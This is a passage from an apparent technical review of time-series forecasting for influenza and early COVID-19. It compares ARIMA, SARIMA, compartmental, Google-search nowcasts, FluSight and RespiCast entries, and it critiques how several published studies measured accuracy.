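Columbia University's compartmental model represents people moving between susceptible, infected and recovered groups, and also used a nowcast from Google searches. SARIMA outperformed it nationally and matched it in Region 5, where first figures were reliable. In Region 9, where CDC heavily revised most first figures, SARIMA was only slightly better than the historical average. Kandula and Shaman's methods also lost more than a third of their skill there without nowcasts. Revisions can't fully explain SARIMA's weaker results, because it also trailed the compartmental model in Region 3 (0.32 against 0.39), where first figures were fairly accurate.

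Inaccurate first figures also worsen the forecasts of other kinds of model. Reich and colleagues estimated that when the first figure was 2.5 to 3.5 points too low, the skill of four leading models fell by 0.29, which is most of a good model's skill.

Reich and colleagues compared the best three compartmental models with the best three purely statistical ones, including the SARIMA model with a seasonal difference. Average skill differed by no more than 0.02 on five of the seven targets. The statistical models had higher skill on the other two, by 0.06 at one week ahead and 0.05 for peak height. The one-week comparison is uneven because it left out the Columbia models, whose forecasts for that week came from a statistical nowcast. Overall, Reich and colleagues judged the differences to be of minimal practical importance.

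The percentage of visits for influenza-like illness depends on how influenza spreads, who goes to the doctor, how doctors record symptoms and when clinics report. A compartmental model describes only the spread, and some of the best ones add a statistical correction for the rest. Seven seasons is a small sample, even with several regions, because the regions tend to rise and fall together.

Using the current season's data matters, whatever the type of model. Lu and Meyer (2020) assessed forecasts over 18 seasons in *Forecasting Flu Activity in the United States* and found that Prophet, which does not use the latest values as predictors, scored worst for forecasts up to four weeks ahead. An autoregressive model designed for percentages did as well as a more computationally demanding method that Reich and colleagues had ranked among the best.

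### What Google searches added

People search for flu symptoms on the day they feel ill, and Google can count the searches immediately. Google Flu Trends, which started in 2008, used 45 search queries to estimate the percentage of visits for influenza-like illness before CDC published it. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, Google Flu Trends did not detect the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 it greatly overestimated the percentage and put the peak three weeks late.

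A critique in *Science* in March 2014 argued that Google had neglected a simpler source of information, CDC's own earlier figures. It compared three estimates of the current percentage of visits for influenza-like illness, using weeks outside the fitting period. Google Flu Trends had an average error of 0.49 percentage points. A model based on CDC's earlier figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.31, and a model that also used Google's estimates had one of 0.23. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up by the same researchers, attributes Google's errors partly to its decision not to use previous CDC reports and partly to changes in its search engine, which can alter what people search for.

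Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, repeated the comparison using CDC's figures as first published. They corrected Google's estimates with a random forest that used the latest three weeks of both series. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimate for the week after CDC's latest figure.

| Seasons | ARIMA on CDC figures | Google Flu Trends | Google Flu Trends, corrected |
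|---|---|---|---|
| 2010/11, 2011/12, 2013/14 and 2014/15 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 2012/13 | 0.43 | 5.75 | 0.62 |

Even in ordinary seasons, plain autoregression was more accurate than the uncorrected Google estimates, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than either. In 2012/13, the correction removed 89% of Google's error, but the remaining error was still larger than ARIMA's. A nowcast that uses a bad search signal can therefore be less accurate than one that uses no search data, though correction makes the difference much smaller.

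Kandula and Shaman then added the corrected estimate to the end of CDC's series and ran ARIMA forecasts from there. The mean squared error fell by 25% at two weeks, 23% at three and 19% at four. Most of this gain comes from starting a week later, because a forecast four weeks past CDC's latest figure is only three steps past the nowcast. The error of that four-week forecast was 0.97, close to the 0.91 for an ordinary three-week ARIMA forecast. The error fell by almost half in Region 9 but rose slightly in Regions 5 and 10.

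The size of the benefit also depends on the autoregression used for comparison. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) added Google Flu Trends data to an ARIMA nowcast as a predictor. This reduced the mean absolute error by 53% when the models were fitted to only the previous four weeks, but by 16% when they were fitted to 32 weeks. Four observations are too few to fit a useful ARIMA model, so the smaller figure is a better guide to the benefit. Preis and Moat used revised CDC data, which probably made the ARIMA baseline look more accurate than it would have been in real time.

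Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015 but gave researchers access to search data, and most later methods were built to combine that data with CDC's past figures. Ning, Yang and Kou (2019) did this for each region in *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*. From 2009 to 2018, their method's error was 30% lower than that of the best alternative they tested.

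### When COVID-19 changed who visits a doctor

COVID-19 changed what the percentage of visits for influenza-like illness measured. COVID-19 can cause the same fever and cough as influenza, and if people put off routine appointments, total visits fall and the percentage rises even when no more people are ill. Influenza nearly disappeared for a time. CDC's *FluView Summary ending on January 23, 2021* (2021) described flu activity as "unusually low".

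The definition of influenza-like illness and the reporting network also changed. Until 2021, CDC counted only patients without a known cause of illness other than influenza, so a patient with a positive COVID-19 test did not qualify. CDC dropped this condition starting with the 2021–22 season, according to its *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. The number of reported visits rose from about 60 million in 2019–20 to more than 124 million in 2024–25. An ARIMA model fitted across these changes treats them as changes in illness.

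Turner, Hulme-Lowe and Nagraj (2022), in *Forecasting Influenza-Like Illness (ILI) during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, tested time-series models on every week from February 2021 to May 2022, for the country and 49 states. They trained each model on two periods, one starting in 2010 and the other in January 2020. In the national forecasts, exponential smoothing had the lowest relative weighted interval score (lower is better) and ARIMA the highest, with both training periods. In the state forecasts, the models differed little when trained on data since 2010.

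Trained on the short series, the neural network was among the top tenth of models for nearly a quarter of the forecasts and among the worst for many others. Exponential smoothing, also trained on the short series, was in the top half about three-quarters of the time, probably in part because it adapts quickly to a new level and has fewer patterns to learn from the past. The test used later versions of CDC's data, so it leaves out the effect of revisions, and it covers little more than one year.

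CDC did not run FluSight in the 2020–21 season. When it resumed the challenge in 2021–22, it asked teams to forecast hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza, as Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

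## Influenza hospital admissions since 2021

The new FluSight target is the weekly number of patients admitted to hospitals with laboratory-confirmed influenza in each state, Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and the country as a whole. Hospitals have to plan for these admissions, and other viruses do not inflate the count, but forecasters have very little past data. Although hospitals began reporting these admissions in 2020, Mathis and colleagues note that reporting became mandatory only on February 2, 2022, and the first two years contained little influenza. Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flusion* that at the start of the 2023–24 season, the series included only one season with a normal pattern. Mandatory reporting then lapsed from late April to the end of October 2024.

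A series this short rules out many of the methods that worked for visits to doctors. A SARIMA model with three years of seasonal lags, like the best one for dengue in Mexico, would have had no data from which to estimate those lags. Forecasters could either use models without seasonal terms or take the seasonal pattern from other data.

Each Wednesday in 2023–24, CDC released hospital admissions data through the previous Saturday, and teams submitted forecasts the same day for the current week and the next three. The newest admissions figure was four days old, compared with about two weeks for data on doctor visits.

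### How often models beat the baseline

In Mathis and colleagues' evaluation, five of the 21 models that teams submitted beat CDC's persistence baseline in 2021–22, and 11 of 16 did in 2022–23. CDC's ensemble, which takes the median of the submitted forecasts, also beat the baseline in both seasons. Mathis and colleagues report the counts as six of 23 and 12 of 18 because they include the ensemble and the baseline itself.

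| Relative WIS (below 1 beats the baseline) | Type of model | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | Autoregression | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| PSI-DICE | Mechanistic | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | Mechanistic | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| FluSight ensemble | Median of submitted models | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| SigSci-TSENS | Time-series ensemble | 1.03 | 1.00 |

In 2023–24, according to CDC, the baseline beat only nine of the 28 models. CDC scored that season on logged counts, so the comparable scores for earlier seasons are Mathis and colleagues' log-scale scores, on which eight models beat the baseline in 2021–22 and 11 in 2022–23. The improvement holds on either scale, but it may not mean that the models got better. Influenza came late in 2021–22, with a second wave between February and June. In 2022–23, national admissions rose to 26,600 a week in early December and fell to 3,000 by the end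 of January. The baseline forecasts that next week will equal this week, which is much easier to beat when admissions change that quickly.

CMU-TimeSeries, a basic quantile autoregression from Carnegie Mellon University, was the only entry to outperform the ensemble in both seasons. It fits a separate equation for each quantile of the forecast, so its intervals do not depend on normally distributed errors. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes in 2021–22 and 87% in 2022–23, compared with 86% and 81% for the ensemble.

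Four other autoregressive entries, labeled VAR for vector autoregression, did badly in 2021–22, with relative scores between 1.30 and 1.54. VAR models forecast several series together, so they have many more coefficients than a single-series model, which is a disadvantage with so few months of data. A plain random walk scored 0.93 that season. Knowing a model's type therefore helps little in predicting its accuracy, and *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* also found no consistent difference between types in the admissions seasons.

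Nagraj, Williams and Turner (2023), in *Evaluating Performance of Near-Term Influenza Forecasters Across Consecutive Seasons*, found that teams generally did not perform consistently from 2021–22 to 2022–23, so past success was not a reliable guide to later accuracy. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, for example, was slightly worse than the baseline in the first season and had the best score of all in the second.

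Even the ensemble's forecasts were unreliable when admissions changed quickly. In late November 2022, during the steep rise, the 95% intervals of its one-week forecasts contained only 29% of the outcomes. Coverage of its four-week forecasts fell as low as 15% in one week of that season. In 2023–24 its 50% intervals missed both the increase in November and the decline in January.

### Twenty-nine versions of ARIMA

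The FluSight results can't show how best to set up an ARIMA model, because teams differ in many ways at once. Felix, Rohani and Drake (2026) tested different approaches directly in *A single autoregressive integrated moving average with exogenous variable outperforms ensembles*. They forecast weekly admissions in the 48 contiguous states for the seasons from 2022 to 2024 and used WIS to compare 29 approaches with the FluSight baseline and an automatically tuned ARIMA model of raw counts.

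Some approaches chose the orders p, d and q by automatically tuning one model, and others used an ensemble of 27 or 64 models. Felix and colleagues probably built the ensembles by letting each order take three or four values, which gives those numbers of models. They also fitted models to raw and to logged counts, and tried four outside variables, each lagged by one week: temperature, average admissions for that week of the year, average admissions in neighboring states, and average admissions across the contiguous United States.

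Taking the logarithm of the counts and converting the forecast back improved accuracy the most. The national average was the most useful outside variable. Ensembles typically did not help, and the best approach overall was a single automatically tuned ARIMAX model with logged counts and the national average.

Felix and colleagues describe the logged model as forecasting from the epidemic's growth rate. In the earlier hand-worked forecast, where counts rose from 100 to 150, the same equation without logarithms would carry forward 60% of the increase of 50 instead of 60% of the growth rate.

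| Weeks ahead | Forecast from raw counts | Forecast from logged counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 191 |
| 2 | 198 | 221 |
| 3 | 209 | 242 |

The intervals probably matter at least as much. If a model of raw counts has errors with a standard deviation of 20 admissions, its one-week 95% interval is always the forecast plus or minus 39. The forecast may be 6 in October and 1,000 at the peak, so the October interval runs far below zero and the peak interval is much too narrow. A model of log counts with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives intervals of 4 to 9 in October and 676 to 1,480 at the peak. The model of raw counts scores worse on the weighted interval score (WIS) both in the quiet weeks and at the peak.

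The national average helps because a single state's count is noisy. If 48 states of equal size had independent reporting noise, their average would have only about a seventh as much noise as one state's count. A rise across the country is therefore good evidence that a small state's increase from 8 admissions to 12 is real. The average also reflects increases in states where the season has already started, and it was more useful than the average of neighboring states, which draws on fewer hospitals. Temperature was less useful, as it was for dengue in Mexico. Because the national average enters the model with a one-week lag, its measured value is available only for the first week of the forecast.

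The ensembles did not help, probably because their members were too similar. Sixty-four ARIMA models of the same series tend to miss the same turning points, so averaging them cancels little error and includes some models with poorly chosen orders. The FluSight ensemble combines models with different structures and data, and the dengue ensembles also protected against overconfident members.

The winning version was the best of 29 tested on a few seasons, so some of its lead may be luck. Felix and colleagues' ranking is better evidence for general patterns, such as the advantage of log-transforming the counts, than for differences between similar versions.

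*Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) added search volumes as an outside variable to an ARIMAX model of influenza admissions. Forecasts using the raw search data were worse than forecasts with no outside variable. Google Trends reports a zero when too few people search for a term, draws a new random sample each day, and occasionally changes its methods. The number of zeros in the paper's dataset rose by 40% at the start of 2024.

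Djorno and colleagues then grouped related search terms so that their combined volume exceeded the privacy threshold, smoothed the series using only past values, and removed long-term trends. The processed data improved accuracy by 58% for national forecasts and 24% for state forecasts, compared with the same model without search data. The gain was probably smaller for states because searches are sparser there. The test was retrospective, and a future change in Google's sampling could reduce the gain.

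### Flusion and borrowed history

The only model to beat the FluSight ensemble in 2023–24 was Flusion, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Ray and colleagues built it from two gradient boosting models, which predict quantiles directly, and a Bayesian autoregression. Flusion's forecast for each quantile is the average of the three models' predictions.

Ray and colleagues trained the autoregression only on hospital admissions, but they trained the boosting models on two longer series as well. One was the rate of confirmed influenza admissions at a selected set of hospitals, which they scaled up to allow for changes in testing. The other was the percentage of visits for influenza-like illness multiplied by the share of laboratory tests positive for influenza, which removes much of the effect of other viruses. They left out the 2009 pandemic and the two winters when influenza nearly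 disappeared.

Flusion's developers then removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. The model's success came mainly from a boosting component trained on three data series and many locations at once, rather than from the autoregression. The autoregression was trained on less data, however, so the comparison doesn't show that boosting would beat an autoregression trained on the same three series.

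Because the admissions record was short, Meyer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations*, used outpatient illness records to estimate hospital admissions in earlier years, which gave their machine learning models a longer series to train on. The estimates matched the timing of seasons well. The height of a peak is harder to reconstruct, because the share of patients who need admission varies from season to season.

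### The long season of 2024–25

The 2024–25 season was severe, with two types of influenza A circulating together (*Influenza-Associated Hospitalizations During a High Severity Season*, 2025). Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon group behind CMU-TimeSeries, reviewed its forecasts afterwards. In the average state, admissions stayed above half their peak from early January until late February.

Delphi's entry changed during the season. It began in November as a blend of a straight-line extrapolation of the last four weeks and the usual pattern for the time of year. The group added an autoregression in December and another in January that also used emergency department visits. In weekly terms, the model with emergency visits is roughly

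x(t) = k + a·x(t−1) + b·x(t−2) + c·y(t−1) + d·y(t−2)

where x is scaled hospital admissions and y is emergency department visits for influenza. According to Delphi's slides from May 2025, emergency visits improved the scores more than symptom searches on Google or wastewater measurements did.

The group examined a sample of forecasts and found that its models had predicted the downturn far too early, and that the purely autoregressive ones were the worst. Good models from other teams had the same problem, probably because these equations use the level of admissions rather than the weekly change, so they pull a high count back toward the average in the training data.

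Delphi trained its autoregressions on the same eight weeks of each earlier year, so that pull depends on the time of year. Admissions had peaked in early December in 2022–23 and in late December in 2023–24, so January and February in the recent data were mostly months of decline. The hand-worked ARIMA(1,1,0) forecast had the opposite fault because it never predicted a decline.

Delphi also reran one autoregression with the latest version of the data instead of the figures available on each forecast date, and its scores improved by about 20%. The gain came while admissions were rising and near the peak, with almost none during the decline. In the two seasons that Mathis and colleagues studied, 94% and then 83% of revisions to state figures changed the count by fewer than ten admissions. But ten admissions can be a large share of the total in a small state early in the season, when measuring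 growth accurately matters most.

Over the season, CMU-TimeSeries had a mean WIS of 139.7, almost the same as the FluSight ensemble's 140.8. The best entry was PSI-PROF at 128.6. Predictive Science, the company that runs PSI-PROF, describes a compartmental model with a transmission rate that can change over time, and a simple statistical model for states with few admissions. Delphi warns against reading too much into overall averages, because scores varied so widely that a few very bad forecasts could change the averages. All the models Delphi examined had scores about twice as bad near the peak as before or after it.

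### ARIMA models in the latest seasons

CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists two ARIMA-type models for the 2025–26 season, NIH-Flu_ARIMA from the Fogarty International Center at the National Institutes of Health and UGA_CEID-auto_AVG_LB from the University of Georgia. The second model's name matches the best-performing setup in Felix and colleagues' study, which used automatic tuning, the national average, and logged counts converted back. Signature Science's time-series ensemble was also among the 37 forecasts that week. CDC (2026) still showed all three in its charts at the start of May.

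These entries were prospective, so they test the Georgia model better than the study that selected it. However, CDC's weekly pages show the forecasts without scoring them, and there is little evidence from earlier seasons. In 2022–23, NIH-Flu_ARIMA submitted enough forecasts to qualify for Mathis and colleagues' comparison of national forecasts, but not for their main ranking.

The season was hard to forecast. Influenza A peaked in late December and influenza B in March, according to the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit's *Immunize Weekly Summary* (2026). CDC noted in February that forecast accuracy had again declined when admissions changed rapidly. That week's ensemble forecast for the end of the month, three weeks past the latest data, ranged from 4,100 to 24,000 admissions nationally.

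The list for December 2, 2026, in CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) had grown to 53 forecasts, but neither ARIMA model was on it. CMU-TimeSeries and Flusion, which use autoregression, were still entered, and a new entry was called ARX23. ARX is a common abbreviation for an autoregression with outside variables.

Incomplete reporting will affect all of them. In 33 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported for the latest week.

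### Tests against machine learning and pretrained models

Many recent studies compare newer methods on influenza data, but few test ARIMA fairly. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more careful tests in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*. They compared 17 neural network models on visits for influenza-like illness and on hospital admissions in the ten federal health regions, one to four weeks ahead. The models included networks pretrained on large collections of other time series and models adapted from large language models. The researchers used only the version of the data available on each forecast date, and also tested models on regions excluded from training.

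The most accurate model for visits was a combination of several pretrained forecasters that the same researchers had developed earlier. Pretraining helped most for forecasts three and four weeks ahead, and it helped more when the pretraining data came from a related disease series than from general collections. Models adapted from language models did worse than those built for numbers. On admissions alone, with about three seasons of data, a small long short-term memory network did best, which suggests that large models have little advantage when training data are so limited.

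Jafari and colleagues describe autoregressive models as strong baselines in FluSight, but did not include one in their comparison. Their results rank neural networks against each other and do not show whether any of them would beat a tuned ARIMAX model. They also scored only the central forecasts, not the prediction intervals.

*A Comparative Analysis of Traditional and Deep Learning Time Series Architectures* (2025) included an ARIMA model of US influenza A cases. The researchers used AIC to choose an ARIMA(0,1,3)(0,0,1)₁₂ from 17 candidates, none of which had a seasonal difference or combined ordinary autoregressive and moving-average terms. The AIC values, around 3,600, are so large that the model was almost certainly fitted to raw counts. Taking logarithms was the most valuable step in Felix and colleagues' study, so this ARIMA model is a weak benchmark for neural networks.

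The opposite problem can arise after a break in the series. *A hybrid STL–LightGBM framework with probabilistic forecasting for Influenza A incidence* (2026) compares a boosting method with a SARIMAX benchmark in Saudi Arabia, where influenza almost vanished in 2020–21 and then rebounded sharply. A formal test indicated that the series needed no differencing. The researchers reasonably distrusted that result because of the break and considered both ordinary and seasonal differences, although a seasonal difference carries the effect of the abnormal year into the next.

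*Digital Prescription–Based Influenza Activity Forecasting in Jiangxi Province, China* (2026) forecast influenza cases 1 to 14 days ahead. The best model with one outside data source was a SARIMA model that used the rate of digital prescriptions. The best model with several sources was LASSO, a regression that drops unhelpful variables, which used prescriptions, online searches, temperature and nitrogen dioxide.

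| Model | Root mean square error (cases per 100,000) | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|
| SARIMA with prescriptions | 0.240 | 0.766 |
| LASSO with four outside sources | 0.240 | 0.766 |
| LASSO with past cases only | 0.248 | 0.748 |
| Persistence baseline | 0.291 | 0.642 |

The two leading models tied, with errors about 18% below the baseline's. Most of that gain required no outside data, since LASSO with past cases alone was 15% better than persistence.

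What is forecast may matter more to hospitals than which method is used. Saha, Woo and Rennert (2026), in *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts*, used machine learning to forecast weekly admissions in South Carolina for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), whose patients fill the same beds. They compared adding up three separate forecasts with forecasting the total directly. In the retrospective test, the direct forecast had a mean absolute error of 156 admissions at four weeks, against 218 for the sum, but the errors were equal at two weeks. In prospective forecasts, the direct method was better at all four horizons. Saha and colleagues did not evaluate prediction intervals, which a hospital would need to decide how much spare capacity to keep.

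An ARIMA model has also forecast measles more accurately than prediction markets, in which traders buy and sell contracts on an outcome and the prices imply probabilities. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) found that influenza markets were less accurate than the FluSight ensemble and added no information to it. Measles has no established forecast hub, so the researchers compared its markets with an automatically tuned ARIMA model. From January to April 2026, the ARIMA model was more accurate in every month and on every scoring rule, with log scores about 34% better on average. Four months of one disease is a small sample, but the traders had access to the same case counts as the model and to any other information they could find.

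### RespiCast in Europe

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched Europe's own hub, RespiCast, in 2023. Teams forecast rates of doctor visits for influenza-like illness or acute respiratory infection, rather than hospital admissions, in 26 countries. The hub combines their forecasts, which look one to four weeks ahead, into an ensemble.

*Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. In most countries and weeks, the ensemble had lower weighted interval scores and absolute errors than the persistence baseline and the individual models. As in the United States, its prediction intervals tended to be too narrow, especially in some countries. Its advantage shrank in some weeks, which the researchers attribute to fewer participating teams, changes in the epidemic, noisier data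 and late reports.

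## ARIMA papers on COVID-19 in 2020

Most early ARIMA forecasts of COVID-19 came from single research groups, which fitted a model to a few weeks or months of case counts and published the result in a journal. The influenza hub, by contrast, scores forecasts that teams submit in advance. *Forecasting the Spreading of COVID-19 across Nine Countries* (Ilie, Cojocariu and colleagues, 2020) listed nine other studies that had used ARIMA or a variant of it by the end of July 2020. Of the studies discussed below, only a study of 187 countries and a study of Virginia compared their forecasts with later counts. The others reported how well their models fitted past data.

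### Two days in February

Benvenuto, Giovanetti and colleagues (2020), in *Application of the ARIMA model on the COVID-2019 epidemic dataset*, used 22 daily worldwide counts from Johns Hopkins University, for January 20 to February 10, to forecast the next two days. They fitted one model to the cumulative total, which they call prevalence, and another to daily new cases. In the text they give the orders as ARIMA(1,0,4) for the total and ARIMA(1,0,3) for new cases, but in their summary of the methods they list ARIMA(1,2,0) and ARIMA(1,0,4). The ARIMA(1,0,4) model for the total has five coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from 22 numbers, and it lacks the differencing that a growing total needs.

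The World Health Organization (WHO) published its own daily count, in *Novel Coronavirus(2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) for February 11 and *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for February 12. The comparison is approximate because WHO and Johns Hopkins compiled their figures separately.

| | Forecast | 95% interval | WHO count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, February 11 | 43,600 | 42,348 to 44,852 | 43,103 | 1.2% too high |
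| Total, February 12 | 45,151 | 42,085 to 48,218 | 45,171 | under 0.1% |
| New cases, February 11 | 2,071 | 1,305 to 2,836 | 2,560 | 19% too low |
| New cases, February 12 | 2,418 | 1,534 to 3,303 | 2,068 | 17% too high |

All four outcomes fell inside the intervals. The forecasts of total cases look far more accurate than those of daily cases, although both describe the same epidemic. The two models' forecasts were also inconsistent, since the forecast totals imply only 1,552 new cases on February 12, fewer than the daily model forecast.

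Hubei, the province where the epidemic began, changed its case definition at almost the same time. Its doctors could now diagnose a suspected case from a lung scan, without a positive laboratory test, so that patients could get treatment sooner (China Services Info's *Feb 13 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China*). *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* dates the change to February 12. China reported 15,152 new cases for that day, 13,332 of them clinical diagnoses (Worldometer's *How to interpret Feb 12 case surge*).

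WHO received these cases overnight and reported them on February 13, one day after the forecast period ended. China dated them to the last day of the forecast, and by that dating the new-case model's upper limit of 3,303 was far too low. WHO left the clinical diagnoses out of its total to keep the series consistent.

Benvenuto and colleagues had warned about this. They presented the model as a simple tool for daily monitoring, said that a more detailed forecast needed more data, and noted that the results depended on the case definition and how the data were collected. Their article appeared on February 26, two weeks after the definition changed.

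They also expected the number of cases to level off if the virus did not mutate. On February 12, however, 99% of confirmed cases were in China and only 441 were elsewhere, so a model of the worldwide total was in effect a model of China's epidemic. By April 24 the worldwide total had passed 2.8 million.

### Errors on a running total

Hospitals need to know how many new cases to expect, but a cumulative total consists mostly of cases the forecaster already knows about, so a poor forecast of new cases can look accurate. Suppose a country has had 1,000,000 cases and 50,000 more occur during the forecast period. A forecast of 25,000 new cases misses half of them, but the forecast total of 1,025,000 is only 2.4% below the actual 1,050,000. The percentage error would be even smaller if the country had had more cases before the forecast.

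Ahmad, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) ran a much better test than most in *Evaluating data-driven methods for short-term forecasts of cumulative SARS-CoV2 cases*, and their results show how small these percentages can be. Starting 45 days after each country's first case, they forecast cumulative cases in 187 countries up to four weeks ahead, moving forward one day at a time until February 1, 2021. The table gives the MAPE.

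| Forecast period | ARIMA | Exponential smoothing | Average past increase | No new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.24% | 2.37% | 4.60% | 5.69% |
| 2 weeks | 3.96% | 4.18% | 7.89% | 9.80% |
| 4 weeks | 7.65% | 7.97% | 13.54% | 16.58% |

The last column is a persistence baseline, which forecasts that the total will stay the same because there will be no new cases. Even this forecast was off by less than 6% over one week. Because it misses every new case, dividing ARIMA's error by the baseline's gives the approximate share of new cases that ARIMA missed. That share was about 39% over one week and 46% over four weeks.

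ARIMA was still more accurate than either simple rule, and slightly more accurate than exponential smoothing. But both rules are easy to beat while an epidemic is growing, and Ahmad and colleagues did not include a harder baseline, such as repeating the previous week's number of new cases. They also report that all four methods forecast too many cases. This must be a sign error, because the rule that forecasts no new cases can't overestimate a total that only rises. ARIMA therefore probably tended to forecast too few.

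### Nine countries, and Romania month by month

Ilie, Cojocariu and colleagues used daily totals from March 10 to July 10, 2020, to forecast the next 14 days in nine countries. For each country they chose the model with the lowest MAPE on the data used for fitting. The chosen models' MAPEs ranged from 1.4% to 4.7%, and they concluded that ARIMA models were suitable for making predictions during the crisis.

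Each fitted value is a forecast one day ahead from a known total, so the error in the total is also the error in that day's new cases. Dividing the average error by the average number of new cases a day gives a more useful measure of error.

| Country | Model | MAPE on the total | Average miss (cases) | Average new cases a day | Miss relative to new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | (1,2,0) | 2.1% | 15 | 34 | 44% |
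| Bulgaria | (1,0,3) | 3.0% | 23 | 54 | 43% |
| Moldova | (3,2,2) | 2.8% | 44 | 152 | 29% |
| Brazil | (0,2,1) | 4.1% | 3,838 | 13,928 | 28% |
| Romania | (3,2,2) | 1.4% | 55 | 255 | 22% |
| Ukraine | (1,1,0) | 4.7% | 87 | 423 | 21% |
| Serbia | (3,1,1) | 2.2% | 29 | 141 | 20% |
| United States | (1,1,0) | 3.2% | 4,674 | 24,698 | 19% |
| India | (0,2,0) | 2.8% | 416 | 6,453 | 6% |

Hungary's model has one of the lowest MAPEs but the largest error relative to new cases. India's ARIMA(0,2,0) has no coefficients, so it forecasts the last day's 26,506 new cases for each of the following 14 days.

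Choosing by MAPE also favored models that fitted the first weeks, when case totals were small. Brazil had 25 cases on March 10, so an error of 10 cases that day counted as much as an error of about 685,000 on July 10. An ARIMA(3,2,1) had an average error of 3,082 cases in Brazil, a fifth less than the chosen model, but was not chosen because its MAPE was higher, at 4.17% versus 4.11%.

In *Testing the Accuracy of the ARIMA Models*, Ilie, Ciobica and Doroftei (2020) fitted a separate model to each month of Romania's COVID-19 totals from March to August and forecast the first 14 days of the following month. They ran every model in two statistics programs, Statgraphics and SPSS, partly to test how reliable the programs were. For most months the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was below 1%, measured on the data used for fitting.

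Some of the forecasts can be checked by using the two papers together. The nine-country study gives Romania's total for July 10. For later dates, the monthly totals and highest daily counts limit what the total could have been. For example, Romania had a total of 50,886 cases by July 31 and no more than 1,356 new cases on any day that month, so it must have had at least 41,394 by July 24.

| Data used | Program | Date forecast | Forecast total | Recorded total | Error in the total | Error in new cases |
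|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Statgraphics | July 10 | 30,915 | 31,381 | 1.5% too low | 11% too low |
| June | SPSS | July 10 | 31,258 | 31,381 | 0.4% too low | 3% too low |
| March 10 to July 10 | Statgraphics | July 24 | 38,651 | at least 41,394 | at least 6.6% too low | at least 27% too low |
| July | Statgraphics | August 14 | 75,717 | at most 71,942 | at least 5% too high | at least 18% too high |
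| July | SPSS | August 14 | 67,467 | 61,972 to 71,942 | unknown | unknown |

The ten-day forecasts from June were good. After the July 10 forecast, cases accelerated and exceeded even its upper 95% limit of 40,608. The Statgraphics forecast from the end of July was too high. It extended the July acceleration and implied 2,240 new cases on August 14, but Romania's highest daily count in August was 1,504.

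The two programs used the same data and orders, (3,1,3), yet their forecasts for August 14 differed by more than 8,000 cases. SPSS estimated the first autoregressive coefficient at 0.27 with a standard error of 20, so a month of data could not determine it. The researchers nevertheless judged both programs effective. They expected Romania's total to pass 100,000, which it did in September.

### Ten weeks ahead in fifteen countries

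Singh, Rani and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of the COVID-19 Pandemic for the Top 15 Affected Countries*, made much longer forecasts. They took about three months of cumulative cases, deaths and recoveries from the website Worldometer and forecast all three from April 24 to July 7. They do not give the model orders. They forecast that all three totals would double in every country except China, Switzerland and Germany.

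The outcome differed enormously between countries:

- **United States.** The total was nearly 1 million in late April, so doubling would have brought it to just under 2 million. By July 10 it was 3.04 million, and it must have been at least 2.84 million on July 7. The forecast total was about 30% too low, and the forecast missed almost half of the new cases.
- **Brazil.** The total rose from about 50,000 to 1.7 million by July 10, an increase of more than thirtyfold.
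- **Italy.** The total rose from just under 200,000 to about 240,000, so doubling was far too high.

These errors are to be expected from a trend model over ten weeks. In late April, Italy's epidemic was slowing under a lockdown and Brazil's was still accelerating, but the models could only extend each country's recent trend. Singh and colleagues acknowledged that ARIMA can't handle changes during the forecast period, and that the slowdown would depend on government action and public awareness. They also said that the accuracy of the Worldometer data was a matter of trust.

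Their validation could not have revealed the problem. They reported AIC values of about 20 for cases, 14 for deaths and 16 for recoveries, and described these as acceptable. But AIC has no absolute scale and can only rank models fitted to the same data, so a value of 20 does not measure how large a forecast's error will be.

Dansana, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Global Forecasting Confirmed and Fatal Cases of COVID-19 Outbreak*, forecast 120,000 deaths worldwide by April 1, 2020. They put the total on March 25 at 18,295, so their forecast implied more than 100,000 deaths in a week. The recorded total on April 1 was below 50,000. The article appeared at the end of October, seven months after the forecast date.

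### Seven simple methods in Virginia

Comparing ARIMA with simple methods is more informative than any of these accuracy claims. In *Short-Range Forecasting of COVID-19 During Early Onset*, Lynch and Gore (2021) tested seven methods on Virginia's cumulative counts from March 7 to April 22, 2020. They forecast one, three and seven days ahead for 133 counties and independent cities, 35 health districts and the whole state. The methods were ARIMA, persistence, a growth-rate rule, exponential smoothing, a moving average, an autoregression, and ARMA, which is ARIMA without differencing.

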